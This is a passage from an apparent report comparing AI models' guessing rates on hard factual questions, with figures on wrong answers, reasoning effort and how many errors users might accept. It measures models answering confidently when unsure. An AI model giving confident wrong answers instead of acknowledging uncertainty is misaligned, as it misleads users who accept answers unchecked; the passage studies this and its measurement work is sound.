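| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly more likely to guess than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave 21 more right answers and about seven more wrong ones. That trade-off is good for someone who can check the answers, but worse for someone who accepts them without checking and could be harmed by a mistake.

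If users accepted 60% of the wrong answers from each model, they would accept about ten errors per 100 questions from Claude Opus 5.5 and about three from Gemini 4 Carbon. This gap is larger than most effects that wording had on readers in the experiments. But the questions are hard, so everyday error rates should be lower and the differences between models smaller.

A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates at 8%. The rate can also change with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

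Developers can change how readily a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. In September, on the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy improved only modestly. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates don't directly describe the ChatGPT that most people use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company launched those models for ChatGPT Work, its programming tool Codex and outside developers, while the Chat tab has its own version of Sol. Artificial Analysis also tested the OpenAI models at maximum effort, and ChatGPT can look up facts on the web.
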